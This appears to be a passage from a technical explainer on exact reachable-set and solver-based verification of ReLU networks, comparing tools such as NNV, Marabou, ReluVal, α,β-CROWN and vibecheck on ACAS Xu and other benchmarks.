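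This value rises from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0. Each half of the interval therefore covers the whole interval after one step, and the next step splits both pieces again. There are 2 pieces after one step, 4 after two, and 1,048,576 after 20.

But the number of pieces can also stop growing after the first step. If the next value is 0.5·s + 0.2·ReLU(s - 0.6), the first step produces two pieces. After that, s is at most 0.58, so the second neuron stays inactive and the number of pieces stays at two. A controller that steers all states towards a target can have this effect.

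The four control networks in the previous section are unrolled loops of this kind, with 9, 14, 19 and 24 layers. The 24-layer network has only about half as many pieces as the 19-layer one. Extending the same loop from the same starting set cannot reduce the number of pieces, because later steps only cut the existing pieces further. The networks or their input sets must therefore differ in other ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of additional steps.

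Most physical systems pose a more serious problem because their response is not affine. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for verifying control loops. One of its 12 benchmarks is a cruise controller that acts every 0.1 seconds for five seconds, or 50 steps. Air drag grows with the square of the car's speed, so a polytope of states does not stay a polytope. All four competing tools use over-approximations, such as intervals, zonotopes and polynomials with error bounds, rather than exact unions of polytopes.

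Solvers can handle control loops too. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, unroll the loop over all its steps and apply branch and bound to the whole computation. Their method encloses the system's nonlinear response between piecewise linear bounds, then tightens these bounds by splitting on either the controller's neurons or the range of a state. Because it bounds all the steps together, it tracks how states at different times depend on each other. A tool that passes only a box from one step to the next loses these dependencies. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over existing tools. The method checks whether the system reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states, but does not produce the exact set of reachable states.

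### Output ranges from a solver

A solver can find the exact maximum of an output, but usually not with one yes-or-no query. The simplest approach is bisection, which repeats the query with different thresholds. In the small network, the query with threshold 1.5 might return the input (1, 0), where the output is 2. The next queries would test 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and so on, until the remaining gap is small enough.

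*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) builds the optimisation into Marabou. The resulting version, MarabouOpt, stores the largest output found so far and drops every branch whose upper bound is no higher than that. In the small network, once a search has found the output 2, it only has to rule out larger outputs. The five-node tree for the threshold of 2.5 already does this, because all three of its leaves have an upper bound of 2, so the maximum is exactly 2. A mixed-integer solver can do the same if the program's objective is to maximise the output.

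The same methods can find the smallest change to an input that causes a particular error. On one digit classifier, Strong and colleagues found that a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to make the network misread one image, while another image needed a change of 0.048.

These answers are exact up to rounding, or up to the chosen tolerance for bisection, but they often take a long time to compute. Strong and colleagues tried 785 queries with bisection, MarabouOpt and a mixed-integer solver, allowing two hours for each. Together, the three methods answered 522. The task in 180 of the 785 queries was to find the largest difference between two outputs of an ACAS Xu network on the input sets of properties 1 to 4. MarabouOpt answered the most of these, with 97.

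Yang and colleagues computed the exact output sets for all of those networks and input sets, though with eight processors instead of one and a five-hour limit. Once the sets are computed, finding a maximum takes one linear program per piece. Strong and colleagues point out that this can be less work than reaching a verdict, which may take several linear programs per piece.

Output ranges also contain less information than the output set. For an ACAS Xu network, a solver has to solve ten optimisation problems to find the minimum and maximum of each of the five outputs. The results describe only the smallest box around the output set. Suppose a classifier's scores for two labels are always either 1 and 0 or 3 and 2. The first label always wins, but its range of [1, 3] overlaps with the second label's range of [0, 2], so the ranges alone don't show that it wins.

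This loss occurs in some set-based tools. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a method for explaining a classifier's decisions. ViTaX computes output sets with stars but keeps only one range of output values per label. It can prove, for example, that small changes to certain pixels won't make the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. It does this by checking that the two labels' ranges don't overlap, so it can miss cases in which the correct label always scores higher.

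### Counting violations with a solver

Marzari and colleagues used solvers to calculate the share of inputs that violate a property. They proved that counting these inputs exactly is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, while NP problems involve only deciding whether a solution exists. Counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula, for example, is #P-complete.

Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether the input box contains an input that violates the property and whether it contains one that satisfies it. If the box contains only one kind, the whole box is settled. Otherwise, the method cuts the box in half and repeats both checks on each half.

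This works badly when the violating region has slanted edges. In the small network, one edge lies on the line x1 + x2 = 1.5, and no finite number of boxes can exactly fill the region next to it. Marzari and colleagues therefore count points on a fine grid. On three networks with two inputs and 64 neurons each, the count took between 196 and 234 minutes. On networks with five inputs, including several from ACAS Xu, it did not finish within 24 hours. Set propagation avoids this problem because its polytopes have slanted edges too.

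CountingProVe, their faster method, gives a probabilistic answer. It works as follows.

1. Sample some violating inputs and cut the box at their median, so that each half contains about as many violations as the other.
2. Choose one of the halves at random and discard the other. Repeat until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count.
3. After s cuts, multiply the count by 2^s to estimate the total for the original box.
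4. Multiply the estimate by 2^(-β), for a small number β, to make it cautious.
5. Repeat the whole procedure t times and keep the smallest estimate.

Each violating input survives s random choices with probability 2^(-s), so without step 4 the estimate would be right on average, even if the cuts were badly placed. Step 4 lowers this average to 2^(-β) times the true number. By Markov's inequality, each estimate is then too high with probability at most 2^(-β). The final result is too high only if all t estimates are, which happens with probability at most 2^(-βt). Marzari and colleagues chose β = 0.02 and t = 350, so the lower bound is correct with a probability of at least 99.2%. Applying the same method to the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound.

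CountingProVe took four hours to find that between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs to ACAS Xu network 2,7 violate property 2. For network 2,1, the interval was 0.45% to 5.01%, so the upper bound is about 11 times the lower. The intervals overlap, so they cannot show which network is safer.

### Bounds on the violating region

Solvers can also enclose the violating region. The *preimage* of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that produce them, so the violating region is the part of the forbidden outputs' preimage that lies within the input set. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, which encloses a preimage using α,β-CROWN's bound propagation techniques and is now part of that verifier.

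The small network shows how the enclosure gets tighter. Suppose we want a lower limit on x1 for all inputs with y ≥ 1.5. The triangle relaxation gave y ≤ x1 + 2, so x1 must be at least -0.5. This reduces the ranges of z1 and z2 from [-2, 2] to [-1.5, 2]. The triangles shrink, and the new bound on y gives x1 ≥ -0.19. Further rounds raise the limit to 0.01, then 0.13, and gradually towards 1/3, which is still below the true limit of 0.5. Splitting the input box and bounding each part separately reduces this gap.

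INVPROP computes bounds for the neurons of all layers under a condition on the output. It includes this condition with a multiplier, much as β-CROWN includes a split. Ordinary bound propagation goes through the layers once, because each layer's bounds depend only on earlier layers. With a condition on the output, every layer's bounds can affect every other layer's, so INVPROP has to repeat the process.

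The result is an *outer* bound, which contains every violating input and possibly some others. Without splitting, it is also convex. The smallest convex set containing the three violating polygons is the rectangle with x1 between 0.5 and 1, which covers 25% of the input square, while the polygons cover 14.1%. An outer bound is enough to find safe starting states for a controller, because everything outside it is safe. On one such problem, controlling an object with a position and a velocity, Kotha and colleagues obtained bounds over 2,500 times tighter than earlier work in less than half the time.

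An *inner* bound contains only violating inputs but can miss some. According to Albool and Shoukry (2026), PREMAP can compute an inner or an outer bound for ReLU networks, but needs a separate run for each. Their method, BernBRS, computes both at once for networks that use Bernstein polynomials, a type of smooth curve, instead of ReLUs. These networks have no exact reachable sets made of polytopes, so bounds are the natural goal.

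Albool and Shoukry tested BernBRS on image classifiers, with targets whose preimages filled about half of each input box. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the inner bound covered an average of 85% of the preimage. For one object classifier with four layers of 500 neurons, the inner bound covered less than 2% of the preimage, and the outer bound filled almost the whole input box. Such bounds are correct but give very little information about where the violations are.

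*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, a method that gives up certainty to handle larger problems. RF-ProVe uses randomised decision trees to propose input regions whose outputs have a given property, then refines the regions with further samples. It provides statistical guarantees on what fraction of the inputs in these regions have the property and on how much of the preimage the regions cover.

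### Proofs that a property holds

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Yang and colleagues caught an error by Reluplex this way, when it reported that an input violated property 2 but the network's outputs for that input satisfied the property. A wrong verdict that a property holds is much harder to notice, because it comes with no input to test. Some solvers can therefore write a proof that a separate program can check.

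The search for outputs of 2.5 or more in the small network ended with three leaves. In each leaf, a weighted sum of the limits on x1 and x2 shows that y cannot exceed 2.

| Leaf | Upper bound on y | Weighted sum that limits it to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | (x1 - x2)/2 + 1 | 0.5 times x1 ≤ 1, plus 0.5 times -x2 ≤ 1 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 times x1 ≤ 1 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 1 times x1 ≤ 1, plus 1 times x2 ≤ 1 |

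Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution. The proof contains the search tree and the weights for every leaf. It also has to justify the bounds behind any triangle it uses, such as l = -2 and u = 2 in the first leaf. A checker confirms that each split covers both cases and then recalculates the sums, with exact fractions if necessary. The checker needs neither a linear programming solver nor a search strategy, so it can be much simpler than the verifier.

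Marabou can produce proofs of this kind, and PICID relies on them. Bound propagation could supply similar evidence. A checker could take the final α and β values for each leaf and recalculate the bound without optimising them, since every β ≥ 0 and every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. The difficulty is the amount of data, because a search with hundreds of thousands of leaves needs as many sets of values.

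Set propagation could in principle provide weights for each star, but exact tools don't usually do this. The proof would also need at least one entry for every piece, which for property 1 would mean up to 1.3 million entries for a single network.

### Reusing conflicts in later queries

A solver can also save its learned conflict clauses and reuse them in later queries about the same network. This is safe if the new query's input set and forbidden region both lie inside the old ones. Any violating input for the new query would then also violate the old one, so combinations of active and inactive neurons already ruled out for violating inputs remain ruled out.

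The small network shows why the new query must not be wider. With a threshold of 2.5, the search derives a clause saying that no violating input has z1 ≤ 0. The clause still holds at 2.8 but is false at 1.5, because one of the three violating polygons lies entirely in the half of the square where z1 ≤ 0. A solver that kept the clause would miss this polygon, whereas stars can be reused even when the new query is wider.

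Many tasks do produce a series of narrower queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* reports experiments with three of them in Marabou:

- **Finding how much an image can change before its label does.** This involves a bisection over the size of the change, in which each query can use the clauses from all earlier queries with a larger limit. For 1,000 images of digits, the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35 times. The number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.
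- **Splitting the input set after a timeout.** Both halves inherit the clauses from the failed attempt, so that time is not entirely lost. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking system, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92 times.
- **Finding a small set of pixels that determines the label.** Here, reuse made little difference to the final result. The average set shrank from about 849 pixels to 844.

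These gains are modest compared with those of Yang and colleagues, who needed 255 seconds to check property 2 after property 1. Learned clauses only shorten a new search, whereas stored stars replace its slowest part. However, a solver learns the clauses during a search it would have run anyway, and it can do so on networks with far too many pieces to enumerate.

### When the extra information is worth its cost

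The times for the two ACAS Xu properties suggest roughly where the break-even point lies. Yang and colleagues also ran ReluVal, a branch-and-bound tool that splits the input box and bounds the outputs with intervals. It took 467 seconds for property 1 and 28,019 seconds for property 2, a total of 28,486 seconds. That is about 10% less than the 31,567 seconds that set propagation took for both. With a third property on the same inputs, set propagation would have been much faster overall if that property had taken ReluVal as long as property 2, but still slower if it had taken only as long as property 1.

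Exact sets are therefore most useful when the network is final and has few inputs, and several difficult questions concern the same input set. Most of the extra information is useless to someone who only wants to know whether a single property holds. If the property holds, the violating region is empty, so only the output set remains. But the extra computation can be worthwhile for building a shield or repairing the network, even if only one property is violated, because a single counterexample gives no information about the other violations.

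The shortcuts that speed up set propagation often lose this information. A depth-first run that stops at the first star with a violation can return all the violating inputs in that star, but no others. On the small network with a threshold of 1.5, it would stop after the first star and miss the two triangles, which make up 22% of the violating area.

Over-approximation can lose even more information. If the program replaces the exact sets with larger ones, a set may overlap the forbidden region even though all the inputs it came from are safe. The filter that Yang and colleagues used for repair avoids this problem because it discards only sets that cannot reach the forbidden region. It keeps the exact violating region for that property, but a second property with different forbidden outputs would require a new run.

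## Do current tools still follow one route?

Most current tools combine the two routes. Tools built around star sets now try rough bounds before they split, and some branch-and-bound tools propagate sets through the network to bound each case. The combination works because both routes split the problem into ReLU cases until each case is simple enough to settle.

### One loop behind many solvers

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, described this common structure for solvers. They first turn every property into a question about a single number by adding layers whose output is positive exactly when the original output is allowed. The property holds if the minimum of this number over the input set is positive. For the two-input network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2) and the property y < 2.5, the added layer computes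 2.5 - y. Its minimum is 0.5, so the property holds by a margin of 0.5.

Properties with several parts need a few more layers. For an image classifier, the added layers subtract each wrong label's score from the right label's score and take the smallest difference. Max pooling can compute this minimum because min(a, b) = -max(-a, -b), and ReLUs can replace the pooling because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b - a). The verifier then runs one search instead of a separate query for each part.

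Branch and bound can find the minimum of the network's output, and Bunel and colleagues showed that two existing SMT-based solvers were special cases of it. Each version is defined by a search strategy that picks the next case, a branching rule that splits it, and a method for bounding the output.

Reluplex splits ReLUs that needed too many repairs, and its SMT solver picks the next case. Its relaxation keeps the two lower sides of the triangle but replaces the sloping upper side with the flat limit a ≤ u. In the small network, this allows y to reach 4, no better than interval bounds, while the triangles give 3. Planet, a solver by Rüdiger Ehlers, uses the triangles but builds them only once, for the whole input set.

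Bunel and colleagues then swapped individual components. Rebuilding the triangles after every split gave much tighter bounds, especially in deep networks. Their best version, BaBSB, also cuts the input box instead of splitting ReLUs. It quickly estimates the bounds that each possible cut would give and makes the most promising cut. These changes greatly reduced the number of cases but made each one slower. On 20 ACAS Xu properties, BaBSB averaged 1.81 seconds per case, compared with 0.0015 seconds for Planet.

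*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) later extended the framework with a branching strategy for convolutional networks with many inputs, on which earlier methods often failed.

### Where set propagation fits

The 2017 framework did not include exact set propagation, but the same loop can describe it. Each star is a case, and the verifier goes through the layers in order, splitting the star at the next unstable neuron. It computes no bound on the output until the star reaches the last layer, where a linear program decides the case exactly.

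Going through the layers in order lets the program find each neuron's exact range on a star with two linear programs, because it has already settled all the earlier neurons. If it recomputes this range after every split, it never creates an empty case. Suppose x1 lies between -1 and -0.5 in the small network. On the star with z1 ≥ 0, x2 must be at least 0.5, so z2 is at most -1 and the program doesn't split again. A solver that uses looser ranges can create the empty branch that β-CROWN had to rule out with its multipliers.

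Both routes can split on the same ReLUs, so they differ mainly in how they bound each case, which case they take next, and whether they keep finished cases.

| Method | Bound on a case | Next case | Keeps finished cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stars, breadth-first | None before the last layer, then exact | All stars advance together | Yes |
| Exact stars, depth-first | None before the last layer, then exact | The star that has made the most progress | No |
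| Reluplex | Linear relaxation with the flat limit a ≤ u | The SMT solver's order | Only conflicts between splits |
| Planet | Triangles built once | The SMT solver's order | Only conflicts between splits |
| Mixed-integer solver | Linear program with fractional δ | Often the most promising bound | No |
| BaBSB | Triangles rebuilt for every case | The most promising bound | No |
| β-CROWN | Bound propagation with multipliers | A batch of cases on a GPU | No |

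BaBSB only partly fits the common picture because it splits the input domain into boxes, and a box can contain several activation patterns. It still benefits from the same geometry, since its bounds become exact once every neuron in a box is stable.

Bunel and colleagues also built test networks, varying one parameter at a time from a baseline of ten inputs and four layers of 25 neurons. More inputs, wider layers and smaller margins slowed all the solvers in similar ways. The team took this as a sign that hard properties are hard for every method. But a smaller margin does not slow exact set propagation, which builds the same stars whatever the margin.

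### Star sets with early bounds

Path enumeration does the same work however wide the margin by which a property holds, which is a weakness when rough bounds would be enough, as they are for ACAS Xu property 1. The tool nnenum, which grew out of Bak and colleagues' path enumeration program, avoids much of this work by first trying to prove the property with an over-approximation and splitting a star only if that fails. According to Ladner and colleagues, nnenum uses over-approximations of several levels of precision and remains complete.

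If the over-approximation avoids the forbidden region, so does the exact set. If the over-approximation intersects the region, the program has lost only the time it spent on the attempt, and further splits eventually produce exact stars.

On the small network with a threshold of 2.5, this procedure visits the same five nodes as branch and bound with triangles. It ends with three stars, one fewer than exact set propagation. With a threshold of 100, it would not split.

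The tool also uses bounding techniques adopted from solvers. According to Kaulen and colleagues, its developers added linear lower and upper bounds similar to CROWN's, alongside zonotopes. The tool still runs entirely on the CPU.

NNV has a similar sequence of increasingly expensive methods:

1. It runs the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs and stops if one of them violates the property.
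2. It computes a coarse over-approximation with star sets.
3. If that fails, it computes a finer one, using zonotopes to filter out neurons that don't need a closer look.
4. If that fails too, it computes the exact sets where possible.

The developers adjust this sequence to the benchmark, for example by starting with a different over-approximation for large networks. A Python successor, n2v, also offers exact and approximate star sets and adds a search for counterexamples guided by the network's gradient.

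If sampling finds a violation, the later steps are unnecessary, but finding none doesn't prove that the property holds. With a threshold of 1.99, the small network violates the property on only 0.25% of the input square. A hundred random samples would miss all of these inputs about 78% of the time, whereas computing the exact sets would always find them.

For networks too large for any of these steps, NNV can use conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. Suppose a program runs the network on 999 random inputs and records the largest output. If it draws one more input in the same way, each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to have the largest output, so the new output exceeds the record with a probability of at most 0.1%. This can be useful for typical inputs, but it does not rule out violations, and an attacker would search for them rather than draw inputs at random.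 A tool that relies on this method alone is therefore not a complete verifier.

### Zonotopes inside a splitting search

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, also propagate sets. They mainly use zonotopes, which are easier to process than stars but cannot represent a ReLU's cut exactly.

For an unstable ReLU with an input z between -2 and 2, the usual zonotope enclosure is

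a = z/2 + 1/2 + e/2,

where e is a new coefficient between -1 and 1. It covers a parallelogram between the lines a = z/2 and a = z/2 + 1. In the small network, adding the two ReLUs gives

y = x1 + 1 + (e1 + e2)/2,

so y lies between -1 and 3. The upper limit is the same as with triangles. The lower limit is worse, because the network never produces a negative output, but the program finds both with a simple sum instead of a linear program.

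CORA splits neurons and inputs at the same time, and repeatedly narrows down the part of the input set that could be unsafe. Such a step could use the formula for y, where e1 and e2 can add at most 1 in total, so an output of 2.5 or more requires x1 to be at least 0.5. This rules out the same three quarters of the box that Clip-and-Verify discarded. Enclosing the ReLUs again on the remaining quarter also gives the same new limit of 2.4, because the zonotope's parallelograms have the same upper sides as the triangles. At this step, the set-based method and the solver do almost the same calculation.

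PyRAT cuts the inputs of smaller networks and splits the neurons of larger ones. One of its rules for choosing where to cut is ReCIPH (Relational Coefficients for Input Partitioning Heuristic). Coefficients help with this choice. In the small network's formula above, x1 has a coefficient of 1 and x2 has a coefficient of 0, so x1 looks like the better input to cut.

Cutting at x1 = 0 limits y to about 1.33 on the left half, which proves the property there without further cuts. The right half still has a limit of 2.67. Cutting it at x1 = 0.5 gives limits of 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof after five nodes, compared with seven for the cuts along x2 in the earlier example.

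PyRAT propagates only approximate sets, but Kaulen and colleagues list it as complete for ReLU networks, meaning it can always reach a verdict. Its splitting search makes up for the precision lost by using zonotopes. On a CPU, PyRAT also keeps its bounds valid despite rounding errors.

### Handing cases to a mixed-integer solver

Verifiers also combine methods. For some smaller networks, α,β-CROWN tightens the neurons' ranges with bound propagation, then passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, can hand individual subproblems to a solver during its own branch-and-bound search.

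This division suits each method's strengths. A GPU can bound thousands of simple cases at once, but a small problem that needs many interacting splits may benefit more from the cutting planes and search rules of a general mixed-integer solver. Once that solver takes over, it returns only a verdict and possibly a counterexample to the verifier.

### Hybrid zonotopes: a set that postpones the enumeration

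Mixed-integer programming can also represent the entire exact reachable set. A hybrid zonotope is a set of the form

{ c + Gξ + Hη : Aξ + Bη = b }.

Each entry of ξ can take any value from -1 to 1, while each entry of η must be either -1 or 1. Fixing η gives a polytope, so a hybrid zonotope with k binary variables can represent up to 2^k polytopes with a single set of matrices.

The equality constraints allow these polytopes to have different shapes. Without them, changing η would only shift the same zonotope, which could not represent the graph of a ReLU because it has a flat segment and a sloping one.

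In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) state that each unstable ReLU adds exactly one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations. The small network has two inputs and two unstable neurons, so it needs ten continuous variables, two binary variables and six equations to represent all four pieces.

The reduction in memory is much larger for an ACAS Xu network. Even if all 300 neurons are unstable, the set needs 1,205 continuous variables, 300 binary variables and 900 equations. With five outputs, its matrices contain about 1.4 million numbers and take about 11 MB, whereas the stars for the network with 1,295,596 pieces would take between 5 and 22 GB.

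Hybrid zonotopes save memory by not listing the pieces of the set, which postpones the enumeration until someone queries it. Even checking whether the set contains a forbidden output requires solving a mixed-integer program, and in the worst case the solver has to search exponentially many combinations. If the query is easy, the solver may never have to visit most of the pieces.

Zhang and Xu apply this to recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one time step to the next. One of their networks imitates a physical system and another its controller. The output of each step is the input of the next. Treating all the steps as one long feed-forward network is possible, but that network grows with every step.

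They instead store the set of all pairs of a starting state and the state it leads to at step t. When they combine the sets from different layers and steps, they keep the shared variables and equations, so every pair still matches a starting state with the state it leads to. The coefficients α have the same role in a star.

Restricting the starting states in the pairs gives the states the system can reach from them, and restricting the later states to an unsafe region gives all the starting states that lead there. Checking safety at every step up to T requires solving T - 1 mixed-integer programs.

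To build the sets, the program also needs a range for every neuron. Exact ranges would require two mixed-integer programs per neuron, so Zhang and Xu use CROWN. Loose ranges may add unnecessary binary variables, but they don't change the set.

The example has two carts connected by springs and dampers, with a state of four numbers. The two recurrent networks have only 4 and 8 hidden neurons. From the chosen starting box, the number of unstable ReLUs rises from 3 at step 2 to 5 at step 3, 6 at step 4 and 9 at step 5. Nine binary variables allow up to 512 polytopes, although many may be empty.

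For larger problems, Zhang and Xu limit the number of binary variables by using the triangle relaxation, which needs none, for some of the unstable ReLUs. They rank the unstable ReLUs from all layers and time steps by the area of their triangles and treat those with the largest areas exactly. In the cart example, a limit of 9 gives the exact sets, and a limit of 2 gives larger sets that contain the exact ones.

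Raising the limit never makes the set larger, but it doesn't always help answer a particular question. In the small network, raising the limit from 0 to 1 leaves the output range at [0, 3], because the remaining triangle allows an output of 3 at the corner (1, 1). A limit of 2 gives the true range of [0, 2].

The cart example shows that the method works, but not that it scales, since exact star sets could also easily handle nine unstable neurons. The guarantees also cover only the trained networks, one of which approximates the carts' motion, so a proof about that network doesn't automatically apply to the real carts.

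### vibecheck

The tool vibecheck combines most of these techniques. Stanley Bak, who created nnenum, and Doug Wehbe, who worked with him on its 2026 version, built vibecheck in two months. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI system writes the code.

According to Ladner and colleagues, vibecheck contains

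- star sets and zonotopes,
- bound propagation, with ReLU relaxations whose slopes it optimises as α,β-CROWN does,
- mixed-integer programming, and
- a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs, which Bak and Wehbe describe as possibly new.

vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, far ahead of nnenum. The two tools differ in many ways (for example, only vibecheck runs on a GPU), so this comparison doesn't show how much any one component contributes.

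Still, the project shows that little now separates the two routes in practice. Bak had spent years developing star-set methods, and the new tool includes them alongside techniques from the main competing methods. An AI coding agent also makes such combinations easier to build, since two people no longer have to write every component by hand.

The result still needs to be checked. An error in a bounding routine could lead a verifier to drop a case that contains a violation and report that the property holds. Such errors can occur in human-written verifiers too, but reviewers of a large program written in two months have a lot of unfamiliar code to inspect. Some solvers can already write checkable proofs, which would be especially useful here.

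### A set or a verdict

Current tools share so many components that it is hard to tell what a tool is for from the names of its techniques. It is easier to tell from how the tool handles a case that a rough bound has already settled. A tool that only needs to decide whether the property holds drops the case, but one that must return the exact reachable set has to continue, because the bound doesn't show which outputs the network actually produces there.

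For a threshold of 3.5 in the small network, the first bound is enough to decide the property, but representing the exact set still requires all four pieces, either as separate stars or inside a hybrid zonotope.

The same tool can serve both purposes in different modes. NNV's exact analysis can compute every violating input, but in the competition NNV stops as soon as a random sample violates the property. The competition awards points only for verdicts, so entrants have no reason to compute the remaining violating inputs.

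## What did the first head-to-head tests on ACAS Xu show?

Set propagation tools and solvers were separate programs before their techniques merged, and ACAS Xu was the usual benchmark for comparing them. Four papers from 2019 and 2020 timed exact set propagation against solvers on these networks. Set propagation was much faster than the SMT solvers of the time, but results were mixed against solvers that split the input box and used bounds that were quick to compute.

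### The Reluplex baseline

Reluplex was the baseline. Katz and colleagues had tested it in 2017 on a subset of the 45 networks, and later comparisons used all of them. Yang and colleagues ran it on all 45 without parallel processing. It took 28,454 seconds in total for property 3, or about ten and a half minutes per network, and 11,880 seconds for property 4. Property 1 was much harder, and Reluplex finished only 28 of the 45 networks within five hours each.

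### Star sets with 90 cores

In the first star set paper, from 2019, Tran and colleagues selected 17 instances, with property 1 tested on one network, property 2 on five and property 3 on eleven. Exact stars were faster than Reluplex on every instance, and 18.9 times faster on average. They were also over 70 times faster on average than an older method that stored polytopes as inequalities. The older method exceeded its one-hour limit on seven instances.

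The average speedup of 18.9 gives every instance the same weight. In total, Reluplex took 15,194 seconds and stars took 1,970, which makes stars 7.7 times faster. Most of the difference between 18.9 and 7.7 comes from the hardest instance, property 1, where stars were only four times faster.

The bigger problem is that the star-set method ran on 90 cores and Reluplex ran on one. Tran and colleagues also measured how verification time depends on the number of cores for property 3 on network 2,8.

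| Method | Cores | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 1 | 653 |
| Exact stars | 1 | 790 |
| Exact stars | 10 | 80 |
| Exact stars | 90 | 31 |

On a single core, stars were slightly slower than Reluplex. Their advantage on this instance came entirely from running in parallel on 90 cores, so it doesn't show that the method needs less computation. The comparison with polytopes is more even, since both set methods ran on 90 cores.

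The property 2 results are also hard to compare with later ones. Tran and colleagues report that the property holds on all five networks, but two later papers found violations on each of them. The 2019 test probably used smaller input sets. The same group later mentioned using subsets of the official input sets for quick comparisons.

An incomplete mode, which encloses all outputs in a single star, proved 14 of the 17 instances without computing exact sets, taking under 14 seconds for each on one core.

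### Properties 3 and 4 on all 45 networks

The NNV tool paper of 2020 used a larger and more systematic set of instances. Tran and colleagues tested properties 3 and 4 on every network, using four cores. They left out properties 1 and 2, partly because these took so long. All the complete tools eventually gave the same results, with the property holding in 84 instances and violated in six.

| Tool | Property 3, total seconds | Property 4, total seconds |
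|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 28,454 | 11,880 |
| Marabou | 19,466 | 8,470 |
| Marabou, divide and conquer | 111,880 | 25,110 |
| NNV, exact stars | 1,371 | 470 |
| ReluVal | 416 | 27 |

The exact star method was 21 to 25 times faster than Reluplex and 14 to 18 times faster than Marabou. Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode, which splits the input box and distributes the parts among processors, was slower than its ordinary mode. Much of the slowdown came from one instance, property 3 on network 1,1, which took 73,560 seconds in divide-and-conquer mode and 3,637 in ordinary mode.

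ReluVal, the branch-and-bound program that splits the input box, was the fastest complete tool. It was 3.3 times faster than exact stars on property 3 and 17 times faster on property 4. Tran and colleagues discuss ReluVal's speed only in comparison with NNV's approximate mode, which took 52 seconds for property 3 but left 16 of the 45 instances undecided.

ReluVal computes lower and upper bounds for each neuron without solving linear programs. It stores these bounds as linear formulas in the inputs, or as plain numbers where a ReLU makes this impossible. It checks the midpoint of each box of inputs for a counterexample, and splits boxes along the input estimated to affect the output most.

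The two methods also differed in which instances were difficult. On property 3, network 1,1 has the most pieces, 70,631. Exact stars took 399 seconds on it and ReluVal took 97. Network 3,6 has only 1,857 pieces, and stars enumerated them in 8 seconds, but ReluVal took 139. ReluVal's time depends less on the number of pieces than on how soon its bounds become tight enough. Still, stars were faster on only two networks for property 3 and on none for property 4.

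### Five hours per instance

Yang and colleagues, whose own face lattice method was among the tools tested, also included properties 1 and 2, which gave them 180 instances, and allowed five hours for each. Reluplex and ordinary Marabou ran without parallel processing, while the rest had eight processors.

| Tool | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 | Solved out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
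| Reluplex | 28 | 43 | 45 | 45 | 161 |
| Marabou | 38 | 42 | 45 | 45 | 170 |
| Marabou, divide and conquer | 45 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 177 |
| NNV, exact stars | 14 | 14 | 45 | 45 | 118 |
| ReluVal | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 180 |
| Face lattices | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 180 |

Reluplex's 161 answers include the false counterexample that Yang and colleagues caught.

Face lattices and ReluVal both solved every problem, but neither was always faster. On property 3, face lattices took 511 seconds in total and ReluVal took 759, but on property 4, face lattices took 296 seconds and ReluVal took 56. ReluVal was also 67 times faster on property 1.

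ReluVal's times on property 2 varied widely, and a user would not know in advance whether a network would be fast or slow to check. It settled 32 of the 45 networks in less than a second each, but three others took 98% of its total time of 28,019 seconds. The property holds on two of these, networks 3,3 and 4,2. The third, network 5,3, violates it, but ReluVal needed 13,524 seconds to find a counterexample.

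In this experiment, the total times for Reluplex and ordinary Marabou on properties 3 and 4 match those in the NNV tool paper to the second, and so do the times for individual networks. Both sets of times must come from the same runs, so they count as one measurement of these solvers.

The reported times for NNV differ widely between papers. Exact stars took 7,457 seconds for property 3 in Yang and colleagues' test but 1,371 in the NNV tool paper, although both papers list the same processor model. The tool paper describes a version that solves fewer linear programs, so Yang and colleagues probably tested an older one. Face lattices were 15 times faster than NNV by Yang and colleagues' figure but less than three times faster by the tool paper's.

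Yang and colleagues also compared face lattices with Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode on seven networks with two or three inputs. Even with so few inputs, the faster method depended on the network's architecture. On the widest network, with 1,000 neurons in one layer, Marabou took 157 seconds and face lattices took 803. But Marabou failed to finish verifying any of the four deep control networks within ten hours, while face lattices took between 449 and 20,033 seconds for each.

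### Ten minutes per instance on a laptop

In 2020, Bak and colleagues tested the same 180 instances on a six-core laptop running twelve threads, with a limit of ten minutes per instance. They compared their depth-first program with NNV, Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode on twelve workers, and Neurify, a successor to ReluVal that they describe as 20 times faster.

| Tool | Solved out of 180 |
|---|---|
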